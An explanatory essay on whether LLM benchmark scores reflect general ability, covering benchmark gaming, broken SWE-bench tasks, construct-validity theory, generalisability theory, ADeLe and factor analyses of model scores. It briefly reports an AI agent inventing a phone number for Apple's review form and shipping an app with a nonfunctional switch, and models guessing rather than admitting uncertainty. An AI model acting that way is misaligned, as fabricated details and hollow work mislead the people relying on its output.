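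Poolside became suspicious because the other scores hadn't moved. Checking one score against others relies on scores normally rising together, so anyone who does it accepts part of the case for a general dimension. The check would also miss training for many tests that raised all their scores at once, because the result would look like a general improvement.

Training can distort a score without anything that looks like cheating. A model that always guesses will get more multiple-choice medical questions right than one that admits when it doesn't know. Kapoor and colleagues point out that guessing makes the model worse at supporting decisions in a hospital.

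It is less clear how much such cases distort benchmark scores in general. Ho and colleagues tested for gaming and found no significant effect on average, but the scores on any one benchmark could still be distorted, which matters to someone who relies on it.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmark creators want to grade thousands of answers cheaply, so they favour tasks that a computer can mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

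SWE-bench looks more realistic because its problems come from actual software projects. It grades solutions by reusing the tests that programmers wrote when they fixed each problem. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description doesn't mention. OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate may not hold for the whole benchmark. But the review found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed.

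OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Pass rates on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only sound tasks would score at most 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, and a model could pass others through a lucky guess or a remembered solution.

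*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual programmer's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, lower than OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks. Most of the difference may come from the definition, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose main fault is lax tests. Without those tasks, OpenAI's count by AI agents under human supervision falls to about 23%, and its count by software engineers falls to about 25%.

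Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent, a model that can use software tools to act on its own, a task that no simple program could grade. The agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote the app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because the agent made a mistake, when it lost track of some login details.

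A pass/fail test would have recorded a success, even though the agent's logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. An automatic test might instead have recorded a failure, because the other four interventions were for obstacles such as a software crash and a login step that Apple doesn't let programs complete. On the narrow view, a low score also applies only to the tasks and conditions tested. A single run can't show how often the agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues present such experiments as a complement to benchmarks.

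### Why scores predict new tests at all

Scores can predict results on a new test, as Epoch AI's index did with METR's time horizons, so they are informative about more than the tasks tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also describes capability estimates that predict performance on benchmarks unlike those used to produce them. These estimates are more accurate there than estimates from scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size and training.

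*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested this claim on 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. All correlations between benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79, and the four work benchmarks correlated with the others almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than a single general factor did, but the improvement equaled only about 4% of the variance in those scores and appeared only with linear methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor predicted better.

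Raji and colleagues, the best-known holders of the narrow view, accept that scores generalise to this extent. They agree that GLUE can show how well a model generalises across the tasks in GLUE, but deny that this is the same as understanding language. By their reasoning, the benchmark that Zhu hid is just another benchmark, and accurate predictions from some benchmarks to another are not evidence about what a model can do outside them.

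Chollet makes a similar argument with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would all correlate, and factor analysis would find a general factor of fitness. That factor would be general only across the kinds of test that people thought to include, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a very fit person could handle any physical task, including one at the bottom of the ocean or on Venus.

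Zhu similarly limits the conclusion to frontier models tested on the work benchmarks. Whenever Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks, the other three were still available to help predict it. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

This answer means giving up the literal claim that a score is informative only about the tasks tested. But agreement among benchmarks still can't reveal something that all of them miss. If every benchmark in a set uses answers that a computer can check, the correlations between them could be nearly perfect whether performance on other work was good, bad or erratic, and only tests of that other work could show which.

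The view's weak point is that it doesn't settle which tasks are close enough to the test for the score to apply. Even the modest claim that a model can do grade-school mathematics covers problems that nobody has written yet, so everyone who uses a score generalises a little. Raji and colleagues give no rule for how far is too far. Chollet formally defines how difficult a generalisation is, but his definition uses algorithmic information theory and depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no general method can compute. In practice, people usually judge by how similar two tasks look, so they may mistake a vocabulary test for a test of language.

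## The case that each broad claim needs its own argument

Two equally narrow tests can differ in how much they show about a wider ability, as sentence repetition and vocabulary did in the Australian study of ten-year-olds. Nobody could have known this just by looking at the tests. Some psychologists and AI researchers conclude that no general rule determines how much a score shows about a wider ability, and that anyone who makes a broad claim has to support that particular claim.

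The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl stated the idea in 1955, in a sentence that Salaudeen and colleagues quote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Theorists agree less about what a good argument must contain. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from psychology and asks which best suits language models. The accounts' differences are easiest to see in the inference from a model's skill at maths problems to its skill at reasoning.

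### Three accounts of a justified inference

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a nomological network, the map of expected relationships between constructs and measures. Suppose the theory is that reasoning is involved in solving maths problems, continuing number sequences and judging whether conclusions follow, that it goes with a good working memory, and that it is unrelated to emotional intelligence. We can then justify the inference from maths to reasoning, without having to identify reasoning inside the model, if the models that do well on maths problems also do well on the other reasoning tasks and on memory tests, but not on tests of emotional intelligence.

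Messick and Kane focus on the steps between a score and its use. For example, a law firm might want to use a model to review contracts because it scored well on a maths test. The firm would have to argue that the answers were scored correctly, that the model would do as well on new maths problems, that skill at maths carries over to legal reasoning, and that the remaining errors are tolerable in contract review. It would need a different argument to use the model to tutor trainees, even with the same score.

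In 2004 the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Borsboom therefore rejects Cronbach and Meehl's starting point. In his view validity is a property of the test, which either measures reasoning or doesn't, however people use the result. To justify inferring reasoning ability from maths scores, researchers would have to identify something in the model that is its reasoning ability and show that it produces the maths answers. For example, they might disable the relevant part of the model and check that the model gets worse at maths and logic but not at spelling.

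The accounts can disagree about the same data. Suppose that models good at maths are also good at logic, but only because their developers trained them heavily on both. The correlation fits Cronbach and Meehl's network. It doesn't satisfy Borsboom, because it comes from the developers' choices rather than a shared ability. For Messick and Kane, whether the correlation is good enough depends on how it is used. It may be good enough for choosing among those developers' models but useless for judging a model trained differently.

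### Freiesleben's argument for the network

Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's conditions are too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend an inference about reasoning but offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

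To build one for reasoning, Freiesleben would start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. If two teams independently wrote benchmarks for the same task, the scores should correlate strongly. A model's reasoning score would be a weighted average across all the reasoning tasks, so maths problems alone could not establish it. The researchers would then compare the correlations between reasoning and other abilities with those the theory predicts.

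If the benchmark results don't match the theory, either the benchmarks are bad or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which the human theory would not predict. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are only beginning to adopt rigorous validation methods.

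Such conflicts are likely to be common. Based on the human theory, Freiesleben expects no relationship between reasoning and emotional intelligence, but Ilić and Gignac, and later Zhu, found positive correlations between all the benchmarks they compared. If tests of emotional intelligence follow the same pattern, this part of the human network will not hold for language models, and researchers who always blame the benchmark may never notice.

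Borsboom's defenders can appeal to interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers have found mechanisms for the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Freiesleben counts these as partial support at most, since they are far from a mechanism for reasoning. Defenders can also accept the consequence that benchmarks don't measure reasoning in language models at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. But he also warns that people who hear the word expect everything that goes with it in humans. If models lack some of those things, the word will lead to bad predictions, and the strict position looks more reasonable.

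Borsboom also objects that no correlation, however strong, is enough. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. That is correct, but it does not settle the case of the developers who trained for maths and logic together.

A defender of Messick and Kane could reply that many claims don't need a theory of reasoning. If a company wants a model to fill in tax forms, it can check whether reasoning scores predict success with tax forms. Freiesleben agrees that such a check is necessary, and he regards the accounts as partly complementary. He expects Messick and Kane's approach to become more useful as attention moves to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. That shift has begun, since the EU's AI Act already refers to benchmarks. His case for the network is therefore stronger for claims about what a model is like than for claims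 about whether it can do a particular job.

### From GPQA to general reasoning

Salaudeen and colleagues combine the two approaches. They build the argument around a stated claim and call for a network only where the claim depends on a construct. An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about something observable or a construct, and whether the test measures it directly.

The broadest of their three claims about GPQA, that a model has general reasoning abilities, is the hardest to support. GPQA has 448 questions. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of them right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question.

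To claim only that a model can answer questions of this kind, the evaluator would mainly need to show that the questions cover the three sciences well and that the results hold in other settings. The claim about reasoning needs five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | What the claim about reasoning needs | What the GPQA evidence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions that cover the different forms of reasoning | Expert-written science questions, all multiple-choice, with little abstract problem-solving |
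| Criterion | Scores that predict results on an accepted outside measure | A comparison with human experts, but none with established reasoning tests |
| Construct | Agreement with other reasoning tests, and separation from knowledge and memory | A gap between experts and non-experts, which knowledge could explain |
| External | Results that hold for other formats and settings | No comparison with other question formats |
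| Consequential | Good outcomes when people act on the claim | No evidence, and a risk that employers replace workers with unsuitable technology |

GPQA accuracy alone doesn't establish construct validity, which here means that the test measures reasoning. A model could also score well by knowing a great deal of chemistry or by remembering similar questions. The non-experts' web searches were partly meant to rule out knowledge as a sufficient explanation, since people could have looked up simple facts. But the non-experts had limited time, so their failure doesn't prove that the questions require reasoning.

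Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, and later work supplies some of the missing evidence. Ho and colleagues found a link between GPQA Diamond scores and METR's time horizons, which is a kind of criterion evidence. This link helps anyone who wants to predict performance on software tasks, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about reasoning, because models that know more also tend to do better at nearly everything else.

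### Why more questions cannot replace more areas

The step from a set of answers to performance across a domain can sometimes be put into numbers. Cronbach and colleagues developed a method for this, generalisability theory, in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the variation in scores according to where the variation comes from. For a test that covers one or more areas of a domain, a simple version is:

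coefficient = model variance / (model variance + model-by-area variance ÷ number of areas + residual variance ÷ number of items)

Model variance is how much models differ in their average performance across the whole domain. Model-by-area variance is how much their relative strengths change from one area to another, as when one model is better at law and another at chemistry. Residual variance is the remaining variation from question to question. The coefficient is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences in average performance across the domain, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

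Suppose the three variances are 0.50, 0.30 and 2.0. These values are illustrative and don't come from a real benchmark. With 100 questions in a single area, the coefficient is 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02), or 0.61. Other designs give different results:

| Areas | Questions per area | Total questions | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
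| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.68 |

Making the single-area test ten times longer raises the coefficient by only 0.01, and no number of further questions would raise it above 0.625. Spreading the original 100 questions over ten areas raises it to 0.91. Even ten questions, one from each area, give a higher coefficient than 1,000 from a single area.

A tester with data from only one area can't detect the problem. Within that area, differences in general ability and differences in strength at that subject look the same, and together they have a variance of 0.80. The tester would calculate 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or 0.98, and conclude that the test was almost perfectly reliable, which would be true of it only as a test of that area.

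Generalisability theory also reduces much of the dispute between the general and narrow views to the size of the model-by-area variance. If that variance were zero, 100 questions in one area would give a coefficient of 0.96, and a model's score in that area would be a good guide to its performance in the others. If it were 3.0, the coefficient would be 0.14, and the score would be almost no guide to other areas. The variance may be small for one domain and large for another, so evaluators have to estimate it for the domain in their claim.

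The estimate also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding much older and weaker models might raise the model variance from 0.50 to 2.0, which would raise the single-area coefficient from 0.61 to 0.86 without any improvement in the test. The same effect inflates correlations between benchmarks when the models' release dates are far apart.

Like a correlation, the coefficient describes only how well a test distinguishes models from one another. The formula also treats the tested areas as a random sample of the domain, so even a coefficient of 0.91 doesn't apply to kinds of work the testers left out.

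### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular new task, which generalisability theory doesn't help with. The method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), starts by rating how much of each ability a task requires.

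The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume is roughly how long a competent person would need to answer. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take better arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared in textbooks or online, which helps to account for memorised answers. How hard the answer is to guess is a separate percentage (75% for a multiple-choice question with four options).

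Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, written descriptions of every level and had it rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

They then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, judged only on questions where no other demand is higher. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, ability in natural-science knowledge was 4.3. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability estimate would have stayed at 4.3. The estimate also uses only the model's own results, so it doesn't change when new models come out, whereas the results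 of a factor analysis can.

Evaluators can compare a model's levels on the 18 abilities with a task's demands. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. For the inference from maths to reasoning, this means that success on maths problems requiring level 3 logical reasoning would be evidence that the model can do other tasks requiring up to level 3, as long as it can meet their other demands.

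Comparing profiles gives a rough prediction. To make better ones, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each model's successes and failures, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each predictor's only inputs are the 18 demand ratings and the guessing percentage, so it doesn't use the text of the question.

They report the predictor's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The percentage of correct predictions would be misleading here because OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 84% of the time.

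The ADeLe predictor had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. This fell to 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues kept whole tasks out of the training data, and to 0.75 when they kept out whole benchmarks. At 0.75, if the predictor is given one success and one failure, it rates the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time. A language model they trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities were also less reliable, since on new benchmarks they were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for ADeLe.

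Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

ADeLe can also check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those they did measure. The best, SciBench, had an overlap of only 40%, and nine had none. A benchmark can do badly because it also demands abilities that its creators didn't mention, or because its questions are all of similar difficulty. Difficulty is also a problem for vague claims about reasoning. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test and below 15% on a demanding one. In a supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026)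 examine 20 more "reasoning" benchmarks and ask how much language models reason rather than whether they can.

Predicting results on an unseen benchmark is harder than predicting results on new questions from a familiar one, and ADeLe does it fairly well. But the evidence still comes only from benchmarks. All the questions were text, few of the tasks required a model to act over several steps, and only about 300 questions were informative about understanding other minds. Prediction accuracy also fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have since released much more powerful models and agents, so the published figures are a weak guide to how well the method would work on those.

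Good predictions don't show that the 18 abilities are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy with only six scales, and the ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of abilities mattered little. Part of the predictive power comes from volume, atypicality and guessing, which aren't cognitive abilities. ADeLe is therefore better evidence that a model will succeed at certain tasks than that it has a particular ability.

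### Whether the standard is too loose or too costly

Requiring an argument for each broad claim is only as strict as the people judging the arguments. Salaudeen and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and they describe these grades as subjective. A developer and a critic could therefore grade the same evidence differently. People can also revise a network of expected relationships until it fits whatever they found. As early as 1947, the psychologist Charles Mosier complained that test designers who looked for statistical support and found none explained the result away.

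Predictions made in advance are the best protection. A developer who thinks that GPQA measures reasoning could predict that scores should correlate more strongly with logic puzzles than with trivia questions, and agree to drop the claim if they don't. Without such a commitment, this approach can be more permissive than either of the alternatives. Someone who believes in a general dimension must at least predict that untested abilities will follow it, and that prediction can be wrong.

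The opposite worry is that arguing for each claim separately takes too much work. A network of 18 abilities contains 153 pairs, and each pair is a relationship to check. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that nobody can create a tailored evaluation for every claim, which is one reason they ask what existing benchmarks can support. Computers make part of the work easier. Freiesleben points out that giving hundreds of tests to one language model is much easier than giving them to a person, and each question needs only one set of ADeLe ratings. Evidence from outside the benchmarks is harder to get. To find out whether a score predicts good medical diagnoses, somebody has to collect diagnoses and establish which were right.

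Salaudeen and colleagues would therefore require stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. They would want strict conditions and independent replication before anyone relied on a model's reasoning for medical triage, but much less evidence for a puzzle game. This is a sensible way to decide whether to use a model, but the lower standard for the game doesn't strengthen the evidence. A claim that is good enough for the game should not be advertised as a general fact about the model.

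Supporting each broad claim with its own study is a bigger burden for AI than for human testing because the test-takers change so quickly. A study linking a school examination to success at university may stay useful for years. A study linking a benchmark to diagnostic skill may take longer to finish than the few months before the next model comes out. Evaluators can reuse the old argument only if scores relate to abilities in the new model as they did in the old one. This is more likely if the relationship comes from how language models work than from what developers chose to train them on.

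## Whether the general dimension belongs to the models or to how they are developed

Whether an argument made for one model holds for the next depends on why benchmark scores rise together. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once.

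The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game go better than any human, could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, good benchmark scores are evidence about any task that draws on the underlying ability, including tasks the developer never thought of. In a contingent world, they are evidence only about the kinds of task developers have worked on, and models could be far worse at a task that no customer asks for. Epoch AI adds that developers in a contingent world have to pay for every point of improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

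### Why both worlds produce the same correlations

Suppose skill at coding and at answering medical questions are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. Each score is the sum of a part that depends on the model's release date and a part specific to the skill. In a sample of models from many years, let the date part have variance 4 and each specific part variance 1. The two scores share only the date part, so their correlation is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models released a few months apart, the date part might have a variance of only 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

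Now suppose instead that both skills also draw on a real shared ability, which has a variance of 1 among models of the same date. It adds 1 to the variance that the two scores have in common:

| Sample | Unrelated skills | Skills with a shared ability |
|---|---|---|
| Models from many years | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Models of similar date | 0.20 | 0.56 |

In the sample spanning many years, the two correlations are too close to tell apart. They differ clearly only among models of similar date, and telling 0.20 from 0.56 reliably requires 45 to 50 independent models. Versions of the same model do not count as independent.

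A high correlation among models of similar date would still not prove that the general dimension belongs to the models themselves. A company with a large budget can train a bigger model and also buy more training data for every skill, so its models may beat a smaller company's at everything. A fair comparison would also hold size and budget constant, but most companies with the best models don't publish how big those models are.

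### Epoch's general component and its Claude component

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its capabilities index. It kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the most similar cases. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, as we would expect whether the general dimension belongs to the models or to how they are developed.

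The next component was much smaller. It had positive weights on benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It fits the general impression that Anthropic concentrated more on coding agents than on advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, a developer couldn't make that choice, because work on agents would have improved the mathematics as well.

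Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for a contingent world, since the component was barely larger than random data would produce. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But developers might spend that money even if the training also helped with other tasks, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

### Removing the effect of release dates

If scores rise together only because developers improve everything over time, the general dimension should nearly vanish among models released around the same time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how the general dimension changed across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the following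 six months, and 64% among later models.

Krakauer argues that scores were most closely correlated while every company relied on larger models and more data, and that the correlation weakened when companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer. If he is right, the strength of the general dimension depends partly on how developers are improving their models at the time.

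However, the three periods contain only 8, 7 and 4 models, and samples this small produce large correlations by chance. In a sample of four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% found in the last period is almost no evidence about how later models are structured. The 80% from the seven models in the second period is only slightly stronger evidence. Their average correlation was 0.73, and a single correlation of that size in a sample of seven has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes the first period's average of 0.90. Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional, and he found no statistically significant second dimension in any sample large enough to test.

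He also removed the trend from a larger group of 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. This is evidence against the simplest contingent explanation, that release dates account for nearly all of the agreement.

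Zhu made the same adjustment to the scores of 96 model configurations. The largest of three factors then accounted for 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points before seeing the data, and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction. That narrow miss matters less than the width of the 95% interval, which runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so the true effect of release dates could be anywhere from nothing to very large. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

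Neither adjustment isolates an underlying ability. Newer models are better, as Zhu points out, so subtracting the trend over time also subtracts real progress. If one ability had driven all the improvement since 2019, subtracting the trend would remove much of its effect. The agreement that remains is therefore stronger evidence for a shared ability than the lost agreement is against one, though differences in size and budget could still explain part of what remains.

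### Separating size from ability

Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines the role of model size, meaning the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model. It uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models, whose sizes are public, on 19 tasks ranging from keeping track of shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Size explained 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a stand-in for size.

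He therefore built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which treats size as a cause of ability and not as ability itself. It has two steps:

ability = weight × log(size) + a part that size does not explain

converted task score = sum of (loading × ability) + an error specific to the task

The sum runs over five abilities, each with its own weight, so two models of the same size can have different strengths. The error term accounts for quirks such as a badly worded task, which would otherwise distort the ability estimates. Converting the scores accounts for lucky guesses and stretches the scale near 100%, where a real improvement can raise a score only slightly.

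In this model the dominant factor gave way to two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. Converting the scores, rather than including size, broke up the dominant factor, since Kearns got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he converted the scores and left size out. The split therefore doesn't show that the general dimension was mostly size. Removing the effect of size from each task's scores, a more direct check, lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size, like release date, explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

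Kearns also hid each task in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task. The much larger error from size alone suggests that size does not fully explain why a model's results on different tasks are related. All 19 tasks came from one collection, though, so the test gives little evidence about work of a very different kind.

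### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, as did Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Kearns kept five, and Zhu mentions a study of 60 models that found eight. If factors were parts inside a language model, at most one of these counts could be right.

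Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so, as the ADeLe Team explains, it can't find an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. Nearly every current model writes grammatical English, so grammar would not appear as a factor today, even though it is a real and necessary ability. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, one of which was language modelling, perhaps because basic language skill probably varied a great deal among the models they studied. Those models were released between 2021 and early 2023, and the largest had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

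The choice of tests matters too, since a set of mostly mathematics and reasoning problems can't reveal a separate factor for, say, understanding images. Researchers also use different rules for deciding which dimensions are too small to keep, and the study with eight factors used looser rules than Zhu did. Burnell and colleagues' three factors fitted their data poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to their small sample. So a finding of one factor means that one dimension was enough to describe how those models differed on those tests, not that each model has only one ability.

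Most people do well on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. An extension of Epoch's index therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older kinds of question-answering. It predicts missing scores better than a single number does. However, only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and they fit more than one set of abilities unless extra assumptions are made, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The data so far can show that one dimension is too few for people and models together, but not which dimensions to use instead.

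### Tests that developers may not have prepared for

To find out which world we are in, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores follow the general dimension on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not trained on. The scores should follow it in a deep world, but in a contingent world nobody would have done the work needed to raise them.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern is missing from a grid. In a spatial memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which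 fits a deep world well.

The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the general dimension. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. Abstract visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from whatever the standard benchmarks measure. With ten models, however, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive, or anything in between.

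Scores also depended on the format of the task. On the spatial memory test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only images and 0.99 when also given a text description, although the text contained no new information. The models' training data may also have covered these tests. Raven published his matrices in 1938, and books and websites have long described both his test and the card sorting test. Epoch AI warns that outsiders can't tell what counts as unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

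ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the benchmark that Chollet began, uses tasks that are meant to be new. The tasks are small games without instructions, so a model has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model scored about 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

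A believer in the deep world can argue that models failed until their general ability was high enough and then succeeded at games that the foundation had not published. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even if ability grows steadily. A believer in the contingent world can reply that the models of March 2026 were already excellent at mathematics, science and coding, and that almost none of this ability carried over to the games. Once the benchmark was well known, developers could have their models practise on its sample games and similar ones.

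The equation behind Epoch's index gives a rough idea of which reading is more plausible. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI (0.21), a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 28 points of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart, differ by 20 points. Either general capability grew several times faster than before, the new benchmark has a much steeper slope, or something specific to this kind of task improved. The last explanation seems the most likely, though the equation is unreliable for scores as close to zero as 0.5%.

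GPT-6 Astra's other result supports this. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points can't have come from greater ability. They show how much a score on an unusual task can depend on the software around the model.

The low starting score is not strong evidence for a contingent world either. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, an unusual benchmark on which models did as well as expected might never have become famous, and the well-known ones would make models look less general than they are.

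### Training in one area and testing in others

All of this evidence comes from models that developers were improving in many ways at once. A cleaner test is to train a model in one area and measure whether it improves in others. If nothing else about the model changes, any gain elsewhere must come from that training. Every area would improve if the general dimension belonged entirely to the models, while only the trained area would improve if it came entirely from how they are developed.

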